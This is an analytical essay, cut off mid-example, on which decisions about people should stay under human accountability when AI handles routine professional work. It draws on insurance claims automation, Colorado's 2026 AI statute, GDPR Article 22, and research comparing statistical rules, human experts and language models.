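# Which Decisions About People Should Stay Under Human Accountability When AI Does Routine Professional Work

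## Routine tasks, consequential decisions and accountability

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide whether a person gets a job, a loan, an insurance payment or a public benefit, which raises the question of who is accountable for those decisions. A 1978 French law restricted decisions made by computer alone, and European Union law has had similar rules since 1995. Software can now do far more of the work than it could then. Recruiters, loan officers and claims handlers use AI for much of their filing, transcribing and drafting, and the same tools can rank applicants, score borrowers and recommend that an insurer refuse a claim.

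### One claim, step by step

In Australia, the German insurer Allianz uses a system called Project Nemo to process claims for food spoiled during power cuts. Allianz's *How Agentic AI Is Transforming Insurance Claims Processing* describes an imagined customer, Laura, who claims 250 Australian dollars (AUD) for spoiled food after a storm cuts power to her Adelaide home for 20 hours. Nemo consists of seven AI agents, programs that each do one part of the job and pass on the result.

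Laura files her claim online. A planner agent starts the workflow and a cyber agent oversees data security. Receiving a claim is a routine task, meaning a step of professional work that decides nothing about a particular person. Transcription is also routine. Laura's example involves no paperwork, but Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes how the company handles claims that come with invoices. Optical character recognition, which turns the image of a page into text, extracts the details, and AI models then check fields such as the invoice date and policy number against the policy data. A misread date can hurt a customer, but the error isn't a judgement about her, and anyone holding the invoice can spot it. The document check stays routine only as long as a mismatch leads to a second look, because closing the claim over a mismatch would mean refusing it. Allianz sends uncertain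 cases to human experts.

The work stops being routine at the assessment, where each answer settles something about Laura. Nemo's coverage agent establishes whether her policy covers spoiled food, a weather agent looks for a storm that matches her account, a fraud agent searches for signs of dishonesty, and a payout agent calculates the sum. In many offices someone summarises the file before the assessment, which is a routine task if the summary only shortens the papers. Nemo's audit agent writes its summary after the assessment. It reviews the process and reports the other agents' conclusions to a claims professional, so the summary also serves as a recommendation. People disagree about whether anyone can prepare a decision this way without partly making it. The professional then decides on payment, which Allianz says happens less than five minutes after Laura filed her claim. The letter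 telling her the outcome is routine again because the decision has already been made, but if it gives the wrong reason for a refusal, she could lose the chance to contest it.

Allianz automates claims decisions to different degrees in different products. It says that Nemo never automates payout decisions, and that potential rejections go to experienced handlers. In its German pet insurance, 49.7% of claims were processed fully automatically in 2025. The company describes human oversight as a principle in both businesses, but uses the term both for a person approving each payment and for people monitoring a system and stepping in when needed.

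### Who answers, and for what

Laura's payment is a small example of a consequential decision, which is one that materially changes a person's access to work, credit, insurance, care, housing, education or public benefits, or the terms of that access. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) uses the term for much the same seven fields, and its insurance entry includes settling claims, with no minimum amount. The governor signed the bill in May 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

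An adverse decision is a consequential decision that refuses, reduces, delays or ends what the person sought or had. If Laura claims AUD 250 and receives AUD 150, the decision is adverse even though she received part of her claim.

Up to three parties are involved in such a decision. The vendor builds or supplies the AI system ("provider" in the EU's AI Act, "developer" in US state laws). The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own decisions, here the insurer. The reviewer is the person who checks an AI output before or after it takes effect. One company can be both vendor and deployer, as when a bank builds a credit model for its own use.

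Accountability is the duty of an identifiable party to explain a decision, correct it and bear the consequences if it was wrong. Liability is the part of that duty that the law enforces through damages, fines or orders. An insurer that reopens a claim under its own complaints policy is accountable in that respect, even if no court could have forced it to reopen the claim.

Explaining a decision, correcting it and bearing its consequences can easily fall to different parties. Suppose an insurer's fraud model flags a claim and a handler confirms the refusal. The handler can reverse the refusal but may be unable to explain it if all she saw was the flag. A clerk on the complaints line can read out the reasons on file but has no authority to change them. The vendor may be the only party that knows why the model flagged the claim, and it has never dealt with the claimant. If the claimant sues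 and wins, the insurer pays.

Colorado's statute divides the duties similarly. Hiring is the best example, because the statute treats insurers covered by a separate state insurance law as already compliant in their insurance business. An employer that rejects an applicant with material help from an AI tool must describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language within 30 days. If the applicant asks for more information, such as the types and sources of the personal data, the employer must provide only what the vendor has supplied. The applicant may also request a review by a person with authority to override the result, which the employer must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable". The applicant can have factual errors corrected, but not scores or predictions.

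Under Colorado's statute, courts hearing a discrimination claim must divide fault between vendor and deployer according to their relative share in the violation. The section on fault does not mention the reviewer. Using the tool is no defence to any obligation under state or federal law. The state's attorney general enforces the new duties. Applicants gain no new right to sue and must rely on existing law for any case of their own.

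### Routine and low-stakes are different things

The routine part of a job can do harm, although people often speak as if it couldn't. The word "routine" causes some of this confusion because it describes decisions as well as tasks. A routine decision applies a fixed rule to standard facts in the same way each time, but it can still have serious consequences for someone. Routine and non-routine work can each have major or minor consequences.

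| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine** | Filing an invoice under the right claim number | Refusing a housing benefit because the declared income exceeds the limit |
| **Non-routine** | Answering a customer's unusual question about a form | Deciding whether a claimant with conflicting medical reports is fit to work |

An officer may need only a minute to refuse housing benefit and may issue dozens of refusals in a day, all in the same words, but each household loses its rent money. Standard cases also have their own kind of error, which is easy to miss. The income figure is above the limit and the rule is clear, but nobody notices that the figure includes a one-off payment of wages owed from last year. An office that sorts its work by difficulty and automates the easy half will automate refusals like these along with the filing.

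Colorado's statute exempts "low-stakes or routine" decisions and processes, and gives scheduling and administrative routing as examples. A standard refusal of public benefits is not exempt, because the exemption covers only processes that do not materially influence eligibility, selection, price or access, and the statute lists eligibility for public benefits among the matters it governs. The test therefore depends on the decision's effect on the person, and the word "routine" adds little to it and could mislead readers.

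### How AI enters the work

A scoring model is a program, fitted to records of past cases, that turns the facts of a new case into a number, such as the estimated chance that a borrower will default or that a claim is fraudulent. The deployer decides what to do with each score by choosing cut-offs and attaching an action to each. An insurer might pay every claim with a fraud score below 0.3, send every claim above 0.8 to an investigator and leave the rest to its handlers. If it then lowers the upper cut-off to 0.6, more claimants will face an investigation, even though the model is the same and nobody has looked at their files again. A claimant who wants to know why her money is late therefore needs an explanation of both the score and the cut-off, which may have to come from two different companies.

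A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, works on text. As an assistant, it responds to requests from the person doing the job, such as to summarise a file, find a missing receipt or draft a letter. Allianz gives its claims handlers an assistant, Insurance Copilot, that flags points they might otherwise miss; the handler verifies the information and makes the final decision. The company presents the flags partly as a way to avoid unnecessary payouts, so even an assistant that decides nothing can direct a handler's attention towards reasons to pay less. An agent carries out a series of steps on its own, as Nemo does. Allianz and the AI company Anthropic are developing agents for motor and health insurance that handle the work from intake documents through to claims processing, with a log of every decision, its rationale and its data sources. In a paper office, different people often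 did the clerical work and the assessment, and the handover showed where one ended and the other began. An agent can do both in a single run, so there may be no handover to mark that boundary.

### How widely people use AI at work

Gallup's tracker, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), reports that in August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. In finance, 29% used it daily. Most of this is work with words. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026) reports that 51% of users in the second quarter wrote or edited with AI, 49% used it for search or research and 16% used it to automate processes. Frequent users told Gallup that they now spend less time searching and writing, though most noticed no change in mental effort (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026).

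Counts of firms using AI are lower. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 19.8% of American businesses used AI in early May, including 33.9% of those in finance and insurance. IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate, based on the same survey, that the overall share had reached 25% by December. The Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so earlier figures are not comparable.

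Small businesses lower the national average for AI use. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, charted the October data by firm size and found that 40.7% of firms with 250 or more staff used AI. The Bureau's working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when weighted by employment. Among very large firms in finance, information and professional services, the share was between 50% and 60%. These firms handle claims and loan applications by the thousand, so the national average probably understates how often claimants and borrowers encounter AI somewhere in the process.

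Surveys of executives give an even higher figure. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms were using AI. But the executives themselves used it for an average of only an hour and a half a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. None of these figures shows how often AI output is used to rank, score or refuse a person, because they can count as AI users both a company that only polishes its emails with AI and an insurer that settles half its pet claims without a human decision.

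### Three positions

Few people object to software that files invoices, but people disagree about who should be accountable when the same software helps to settle a claim. One position is that machines should do the routine tasks and people should make the decisions about people. Another is that decisions should be judged by their results, such as how often they are wrong and whom the errors harm, and that a machine should decide wherever it has the better record. The third is that who or what makes each decision matters less, and that the organisation should be accountable for it rather than the reviewer who signed it off.

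## The case for automating routine work and reserving decisions about people

Defenders of the first position, which keeps decisions about people for people, seldom set it out step by step, but the argument behind it has four premises:

1. When a routine task goes wrong, someone in the organisation can usually spot the error and undo it, and the organisation bears most of the cost.
2. When a consequential decision goes wrong, the cost falls on a person who did not choose the tool and often cannot see the mistake.
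3. The organisation owes that person reasons for the decision.
4. Saving time and money can justify risks that an organisation takes itself, but not risks that it puts on people to whom it owes reasons.

So efficiency is enough to justify automating routine tasks and not enough to justify automating consequential decisions.

That conclusion is too weak to support the position. An insurer could accept all four premises and still let software refuse claims on the ground that it makes fewer mistakes than human claims handlers. Reserving the decision for a person requires a fifth premise, that only a human decision-maker can give the claimant what the organisation owes her, and most of the disagreement is about this premise.

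Suppose a program files a plumber's invoice under the wrong claim number. The next handler to open the file notices the invoice among receipts for spoiled food and moves it, and the office loses ten minutes. By contrast, a household wrongly refused housing benefit over a one-off payment of back wages is told only that it earns too much. The office saves the money it would have paid, so it has little reason to look for such errors.

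The word "usually" in the first premise matters because errors in routine work such as bookkeeping can do serious harm. When the British Post Office's Horizon software showed shortfalls that did not exist, the Post Office blamed the people who ran its branches, and courts convicted hundreds of them. A defender of the argument can answer that the harm came from the decisions to dismiss and prosecute, which people made. That answer preserves the premise but raises a problem for the position as a whole, because the people making those decisions relied on the ledger and did not protect the accused.

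### Where the argument comes from

The economists Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) gave "routine" its technical meaning in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*. They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit rules, and non-routine if nobody understands the rules well enough to program them. They classed record-keeping as routine and managing staff as non-routine. Using US data from 1960 to 1998, they found that industries that computerised faster cut back on routine labour and used more people for non-routine problem-solving. Their distinction was meant to explain the labour market, and it depends on which rules programmers can write down. By their definition, refusing housing benefit to anyone above a fixed income limit is routine, while summarising a medical file was non-routine, though a language model can now do it in seconds.

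Joseph Weizenbaum, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology computer scientist who in the 1960s wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, argued for an ethical limit on what computers should do. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he distinguished deciding, a calculation that can be programmed, from choosing, which takes judgement and draws on lived experience. He conceded that a computer might sometimes reach the correct result in a court case or a psychiatric assessment, but thought it should not have the job because it would reach that result on grounds that no human being ought to accept. Greater accuracy does not weaken this argument, because the objection is to the grounds for the decision, but the argument offers little to a claimant who mainly wants the right answer.

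The best-known version of the argument is a slide attributed to a 1979 IBM training course, which says that "a computer can never be held accountable" and therefore must never make a management decision. The attribution is plausible but unconfirmed. Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traced the image to a February 2017 Twitter post by someone who had found the page among their father's work papers. A flood destroyed the original in 2019. IBM's archivist searched several times without finding a copy, though branch offices apparently often made material that nobody archived. The slide's conclusion follows only if no one else can answer for what the computer does, but the company that uses the computer can pay a fine.

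Law professor Danielle Citron approached the question through public benefits in *Technological Due Process* (2008), named after the US constitutional guarantee of notice and a fair hearing before the government takes something away from a person. In Colorado, programmers translating regulations into code had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits software, which went on to make hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions. Each mistake in this seemingly clerical work changed the law for everyone it affected, with no hearing or public notice. Citron wanted systems to record how they reached each result, and hearing officers to explain in detail why they relied on a system's result. She thought agencies could automate decisions about people that follow fixed rules, but should leave policies that call for discretion to officials.

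Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at Oxford, comes closest to defending the fifth premise directly. In *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* he argues from individual justice, the idea that a decision-maker should judge a case on its own facts and not by generalising from other cases. Two borrowers might have the same record of missed payments, but one missed hers because her bank had frozen her account by mistake. A scoring model gives both the same score unless its data include the reason. More data would place her in a smaller group of similar borrowers, but she would still get that group's score. A loan officer can ask whether something about her case breaks the usual link between missed payments and default. Decisions become less consistent, though, because another officer may not ask.

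### Article 22 of the GDPR

European law has the most developed right to a human decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble's two examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without any human involvement.

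An organisation may automate such a decision only if it needs to do so to enter into or perform a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain suitable safeguards. The article allows organisations to use sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, for these decisions only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest. The preamble also mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but it is not binding, and lawyers disagree about whether other articles create that right.

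Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, points out that people design every such system, choose its training data and maintain it, so no decision is automated from start to finish. On this reading, the right can only be about timing, in that a person must look at the case after the machine has dealt with it. Under official EU guidance, Article 22 does not apply if a reviewer considers other factors before making the decision final, but the regulation gives no test for the quality of that review. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the vast majority of AI systems in use probably fall outside the "solely automated" category, which leaves people without this protection even when human involvement is minimal. The EU's highest court has narrowed this gap for credit scores in its SCHUFA judgment.

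France's 1978 law on computing and civil liberties barred courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. It barred public authorities and private bodies only from making decisions based solely on such a profile. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive told member states to create a similar right against decisions based solely on automated processing meant to evaluate someone's personal aspects, such as creditworthiness. Huq finds that neither law had much practical effect. Only one German ruling seems to have touched on the 1995 right, and it held that the right did not cover credit scoring. There is little record of why the directive's drafters included the right, so the history is of limited help in working out the right's purpose.

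Article 22 has not changed in 2026, but it might. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU data law. It would turn Article 22 from a right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions, and would let them use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandons a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a draft of the member states' first compromise text left the change out. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had yet to adopt its own, and talks cannot start until it does. The United Kingdom's Data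 (Use and Access) Act 2025 already goes further, permitting most automated decisions, subject to safeguards, while keeping the tighter restriction for sensitive data.

Outside Europe the idea is popular, though often in weaker forms. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those endorsing the idea, though some endorsements are only ethics guidelines. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court ruled that a risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, but it let judges keep using the scores. Colorado's new statute also gives people a right to have a person review a decision after it is made, where "commercially reasonable". None of these measures reserves the decision for a human being in the way Weizenbaum wanted.

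### Objections to prediction itself

Some critics think that adding a reviewer doesn't solve the problem, because the problem is what the organisation asks the software to do. Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, examine systems that use machine learning to predict people's futures and then use those predictions to make decisions about them. Their cases include software for hiring, lending, life insurance, bail and child-protection screening.

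Wang and colleagues find seven recurring faults in systems that use predictions about people to make decisions about them. An accurate prediction may not point to a good decision, because knowing who is likely to fail a course does not tell a college what would help. The outcome in the data often stands in for the one that matters, as when a model trained on arrests is used to predict crime. The people subject to the decisions differ from those in the training data. Life outcomes may be hard to predict at all. Error rates differ between groups in ways that technical adjustments cannot fully repair. People have no good way to contest a forecast, and some learn to game it. Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems should count as illegitimate until those who build and use them show otherwise.

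The evidence that people's outcomes are hard to predict is strong but limited. Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 on a contest in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about each family to predict six outcomes for children and their families, including school grades and eviction. The best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple model with four variables. Newer software could improve on them, but only if the records contain the necessary information, and much of what determines whether a tenant keeps up with the rent happens after the landlord runs the check.

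Forecasts are also hard to review. A reviewer can compare a transcribed invoice with the original, but she has nothing to compare with a forecast that an applicant will resign within a year. If the employer rejects the applicant, nobody will find out whether the forecast was right. The reviewer can correct the facts used to make the forecast, but she can only replace the forecast itself with her own guess.

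This view is stricter than Article 22 because having a person sign off on a decision does not satisfy it. It is also narrower because it covers only predictions of what someone will do. Checking whether a policy covers spoiled food involves no prediction, and a fraud score estimates whether someone has already lied. Lending is the hard case for Wang and colleagues because a lender has to judge whether the borrower will repay, and a loan officer's judgment is also a forecast. Their presumption allows a lender to use a model it can show is sound. That is a reasonable demand, but it makes the argument about evidence rather than about keeping the decision for people.

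### Huq's case against the right

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, has written the fullest case against a right to a human decision. He looks for an interest that only a human decision could protect and finds none. His argument is about governments that hand out benefits or use coercion, not private employers or insurers, though most of his reasoning also applies to them.

Dignity is the obvious argument for reserving decisions about people for humans, who do not always protect it. An official with a full waiting room may judge a claimant in minutes, take a dislike to her and discuss her failings in front of others. Huq suggests that some people on welfare, which carries a stigma, would find a machine less humiliating. Human decisions can also be just as hard to understand. A criminal defendant may be as baffled by court procedure as a borrower is by a credit model.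 Governments often act without giving reasons, and when a machine decides, people have already supplied the reasons by choosing its goal and its data.

That last point is the least persuasive. Knowing why a designer included income in a model doesn't help a particular household understand why the office counted a one-off payment as regular income, and the household needs to understand that to contest the refusal.

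Huq is more careful about individual justice, and borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. A laptop's screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Its owner, who is out, can bet that the screen is blue now, while a friend who walks past can see that it is. If the screen had been red, the friend would have known, but the owner would still have bet on blue. Statistical evidence resembles the owner's bet. Huq sees no general objection to using it for predictions, but accepts that it is less suited to establishing what someone did, at least where the purpose is to deter or to blame.

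Insurance fraud is a case of that kind. If an insurer rejects a claim as dishonest because similar claims often are, it accuses the claimant because of what other people did. Binns's principle is strongest here. However, the insurer's decision lacks evidence about the claimant herself, and software can also examine such evidence, for example by reading a receipt or comparing two photographs. Huq makes the same point when he says that machines are not limited to group statistics and that officials will not necessarily look beyond them.

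The hardest case for Huq's argument is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was corrected only when one conscientious official looked into the result. Huq still does not think everyone in her position should have access to such an official. People with money, education or confidence are more likely to appeal, whether or not they are right. Officials who hear the appeals will reverse some correct refusals along with the wrong ones, and each undeserved grant may use up money that a needy applicant could have had. He also cites federal sentencing in the United States, where differences between judges grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled, after the Supreme Court loosened the guidelines in 2005. Huq would rather repair the system than hear individual complaints. He proposes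 a right to a well-calibrated machine decision, made by a tool that uses sound data and meets legal standards of fairness and privacy.

Huq is right that a system can get worse overall even as a reviewer corrects one case, and how often this happens has to be tested in experiments on reviewers. But Taylor needed somewhere to live, and an audit that improved the background check a year later would not have housed her. Accountability includes the duty to correct an individual decision for the person it affects. Huq answers that the law always tolerates some errors, as criminal trials do by convicting on proof beyond reasonable doubt. But criminal courts also hear appeals, and accepting that a process will make mistakes does not justify leaving a known mistake uncorrected.

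Huq also concedes more than his conclusion suggests. He would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical component, and from any where no measurable outcome captures what the decision-maker cares about, such as the evaluation of teachers. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations, so listing the failings of human decision-makers does not show that replacing them would be an improvement. It is hard to say which decisions involve such considerations. Assessing whether someone with conflicting medical reports is fit to work plainly does, but comparing an income with a limit does not seem to, unless one counts the choice of limit, which a legislature has already made.

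### When the decision is itself routine

Many consequential decisions resemble that comparison, which is a problem for any argument that divides work into clerical tasks and decisions about people. The Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) starts from the IBM slide but grants that automation can be useful for tedious, routine decisions with clear and consistent criteria. As Huq observes, where the law fixes in advance which facts count, a person who listens to an applicant cannot use most of what she says. An official who relaxes the income limit out of sympathy for an applicant is breaking the rule.

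The usual objection is that applying fixed rules still means interpreting facts. The household with the back wages exceeded a clear limit because someone judged a one-off payment to be income. Citron's Colorado example shows that translating a rule into code also takes judgement. Both objections are sound, but they only support having someone answer for the translation and someone take up disputed facts. They don't show that an official should make every decision from the start. If the figures are undisputed and the applicant qualifies, it is hard to see what she gains by waiting for a caseworker to confirm it.

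Citron allows for some consequential decisions to be automated when she separates fixed rules from policies that need discretion. Article 22 also allows automated decisions under its exceptions, with a right to human intervention. The strict form of the position, which would reserve every consequential decision for humans, has to treat the income check and the fitness-to-work assessment alike, which its premises don't justify.

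### When human reasons are rationalisations

Another objection to the premise that organisations owe people reasons is that humans often make up their reasons after deciding. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers picked the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned its position when asked why. A loan officer who distrusts an applicant's accent could likewise write "insufficient savings" on the form and sincerely believe it. If the reasons people give can differ so much from what caused their decisions, a claimant seems to gain little from insisting on a reason from a person.

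A stated reason is useful to a claimant even if it doesn't report what the officer was thinking, because it commits the organisation to a ground that it then has to defend. "Insufficient savings", for example, is a statement about her file that she can check against her bank balance. She can also ask whether the bank lends to other people with the same savings. If the statement is false, or the bank applies it only to her, she has a case.

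So the duty to give reasons survives, but the reply weakens the case for reserving decisions for people. If what matters is that the claimant can test the ground for a decision, a program that applies an income limit can provide that ground as well as an official can, and more consistently. A score from a machine-learning model is harder to explain, because a plain-language reason may leave out much of what determined it, though an official's reason may also leave out much of what influenced the decision.

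Language models add a further complication because they can also write the reasons for a decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to cut the time for a ruling on contested unemployment benefits from three hours to five minutes. The tool reads the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommends approving, denying or modifying the claim, and writes a supporting analysis. Agreeing is easier for the human referee, who only has to sign the ruling. A referee who disagrees has to revise it, and the agency then investigates the discrepancy.

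A claimant in Nevada would receive a document with reasons and a referee's name on it, which formally meets the argument's requirements. She could still test those reasons against the evidence, but she could not know whether the referee would have found them convincing without the draft or could defend them if she appealed. People who sign reasons make them their own only after considering whether the opposite result might be right, and five minutes is not long to do that in a case that used to take three hours.

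### Which premises survive

The premise about who bears the error still holds despite these objections. The claimant still has no say in the choice of tool, and still can't tell from a refusal letter most of the ways in which the refusal could be wrong. The organisation also still has a duty to give reasons, in the sense of stating a ground that the person can test and the organisation will defend. But the claim about routine tasks holds only where somebody is likely to notice an error before it affects a decision. Filing usually meets that condition, but translating a benefits law into code doesn't, even if it looks clerical.

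Efficiency benefits the people affected by decisions more than the fourth premise assumes. An unemployed person who gets a correct ruling this week instead of next month gains at least as much from the speed as the agency does. The premise is a sound objection to an organisation shifting risk onto people merely to save itself money, but not to an employer using software that it has good evidence wrongly rejects fewer applicants than its recruiters do.

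The fifth premise fails as a general rule. A person needs to decide when the outcome depends on interpreting a standard, such as fitness to work, or on a moral judgement that no rule has settled. For decisions under fixed rules, the argument supports only a requirement that applicants can reach an official who will examine a disputed fact and has the authority to change the result. The household with the back wages didn't need a person to make the first decision, provided it could reach such an official before the rent was due.

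## The case for judging decisions by their results, whoever makes them

The household that lost its housing benefit over back wages wanted the office to calculate its income correctly, and probably cared less about who did the calculation. The second position starts from that interest. People who apply for a loan, a job or a benefit need a decision that is correct, that would be the same whoever handled the application, and that does not depend on their race or sex. If a program makes fewer mistakes than the staff, an organisation that leaves the decision to the staff will turn away people it should have accepted, and those people will be harmed by a principle they never agreed to. On this view, whichever is more accurate should decide, and the organisation should answer for the measured results.

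On this argument, decisions should go to whoever makes them better, whether a person or a machine, so an employer whose recruiters choose better than its software should keep the recruiters. But applying this argument requires evidence about who decides better, and someone has to be able to collect it.

### Statistical rules and expert judgement

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether an expert or a statistical rule predicts people's behaviour better when both have the same information. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells the earliest comparison he found, which came from the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 1,000 men by adding up points on 21 yes-or-no factors, such as whether they had ever held a job. Of the men his score classified as safe to release, 86% kept to their parole, compared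 with 85% and 80% of the men whom two prison psychiatrists thought safe. Of the men it classified as likely violators, 51% did violate, compared with 30% and 51% of those the psychiatrists expected to. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess's score classified everyone.

Later reviews found much the same. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of health and behaviour and found rules about 10% more accurate than experts on average. In Recht's breakdown of their 136 comparisons, the rule won by roughly five percentage points or more in 46%, the two were about level in 48%, and the expert clearly won in fewer than 6%. When a rule only equals the expert, it saves the organisation money but doesn't judge the applicant more accurately, though it may still treat her more consistently.

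Experts disagree with one another more than their managers expect. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes an insurer whose claims adjusters set payouts that differed by a median of 43% for identical claims, so a claimant might receive $1,000 from one adjuster and more than $1,400 from another. Its underwriters' prices for identical policies differed by 55%. Senior executives in a separate survey guessed about 10%. Courts have a similar problem. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), rules that closely described one judge's decisions made far more errors on other judges' cases.

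Recht accepts Meehl's finding but thinks the scoring method nearly guarantees it. Suppose that 70% of borrowers with a certain record repay. If *p* is the forecast chance of repayment and the penalty is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the average penalty for that group is 0.7(1 − *p*)² + 0.3*p*². The penalty is lowest, at 0.21, when *p* is 0.7. A more confident loan officer who forecasts 0.9 gets an average penalty of 0.25. If we judge forecasts by their average penalty, the best forecast is the past rate for people with the same record, which is what statistical rules calculate. This result holds for questions with a few possible answers and a fixed set of recorded facts. Meehl thought that open-ended questions still needed a clinician.

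### Tests on language models

Meehl's evidence concerns rules fitted to recorded outcomes. A language model assessing a loan application has not been trained on that lender's records, so the success of parole scores is weak evidence for trusting it.

Language models have done badly on tables of figures. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a set of labelled cases and asked it to classify new ones in a single pass, without running code. It did worse than simple statistical methods across 11 datasets. Its accuracy fell as the number of columns grew, while the accuracy of eight conventional methods held steady or improved. With about 16 or more columns, it usually did no better than always guessing the more common outcome.

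Loan files often have more fields than that. In *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers*, AlMarri, Marti and colleagues (2025) compared three small language models with a conventional model on 21-column records from the US lender LendingClub. They concluded that language models had clear limits as stand-alone predictors of default. The language models' stated reasons also often did not match the inputs that had influenced their predictions. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (2026) had a GPT model play the borrower and predict whether the loan would fail. With a simple first prompt, the model ranked good and bad loans about as well as chance would.

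A language model could still be part of an accurate system. A model that can run code can fit a conventional statistical rule, which then produces the forecast. Newer models may also do better unaided. But a lender that pastes applications into a chatbot can't cite Meehl's results to defend the practice.

Tests on written cases have had mixed results. In *Edustories* (2026), education experts predicted how real classroom interventions had turned out with 57% to 64% accuracy, and language models managed 46% to 58%. Models have done better at applying stated rules. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy had swayed the judges. In a later test on which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute, AI models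 applied the rules consistently and without mistakes, while human judges made some errors, according to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Posner was uneasy about the models' rigidity, because law students are just as rigid and few people would want them as judges.

Some decisions have no agreed result to measure. In *Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency*, Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues (2026) asked 35 Polish physicians and psychologists and seven language models whether people in fictional case files needed long-term care from someone else. The answer to that question decides access to disability support. The answers in neither group tracked the same assessor's rating of how well the person functioned. The models and the physicians granted support less often than the psychologists did, and tended to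 read "basic life needs" as survival and self-care, leaving out communication and social contact. Measuring accuracy can't settle which reading is right, because no one can count errors until someone has chosen a reading. The sample was small and the assessors volunteered, but a larger sample wouldn't remove this difficulty.

### Decisions that an auditor can rerun

Even where people and programs are equally accurate, a program may be easier to hold to account. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) makes this argument about screening decisions, such as whom to hire or admit. A court that suspects discrimination has to work out why a manager rejected someone, and the manager may lie or may not know. Nor can the court rerun his decision with a male applicant in place of a female one, as it could with a program.

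Kleinberg and colleagues distinguish two programs that people usually treat as one: a screener, which scores each applicant, and a trainer, which produces the screener from past cases. The trainer's builders choose which outcome to predict, which facts to offer as predictors, and which past cases and procedure to use. A police force whose screener predicts arrest numbers will get recruits who make arrests, and it would get different recruits if the screener predicted rapport with residents. The builders' choices mechanically determine the screener, so any unfairness the design adds must come from one of them.

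An auditor with access to both the program that trains the model and the program that scores applicants can change one fact about an applicant and see whether the score changes. She can also retrain the model to predict a different outcome and measure how much of the gap between men and women disappears. She can't learn this by reading the code. Checking that the builders left out race isn't enough either, because a neighbourhood or school can stand in for it. Including race sometimes makes a forecast fairer. For example, if teachers write weaker references for Black pupils than their later grades justify, a model can correct for this only if it has data on race.

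The argument explicitly requires the organisation to store the training data and both programs and open them to inspection. Without such safeguards, according to the same paper, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now. Many uses of language models would not meet this condition. An employer that ranks CVs with a vendor's model seldom holds the training data, and the vendor may replace the model before anyone complains. The employer can still swap the names on a thousand CVs and compare the rankings, if it still has access to the same version. It can't rely on the model's explanations of its rankings, given what AlMarri and colleagues found about loans.

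### Two lenders with the same accuracy

A single accuracy figure can leave out most of what an applicant would want to know. Suppose two lenders, North and South, each receive 500 applications from group A and 500 from group B. In each group, 400 applicants would repay and 100 would default.

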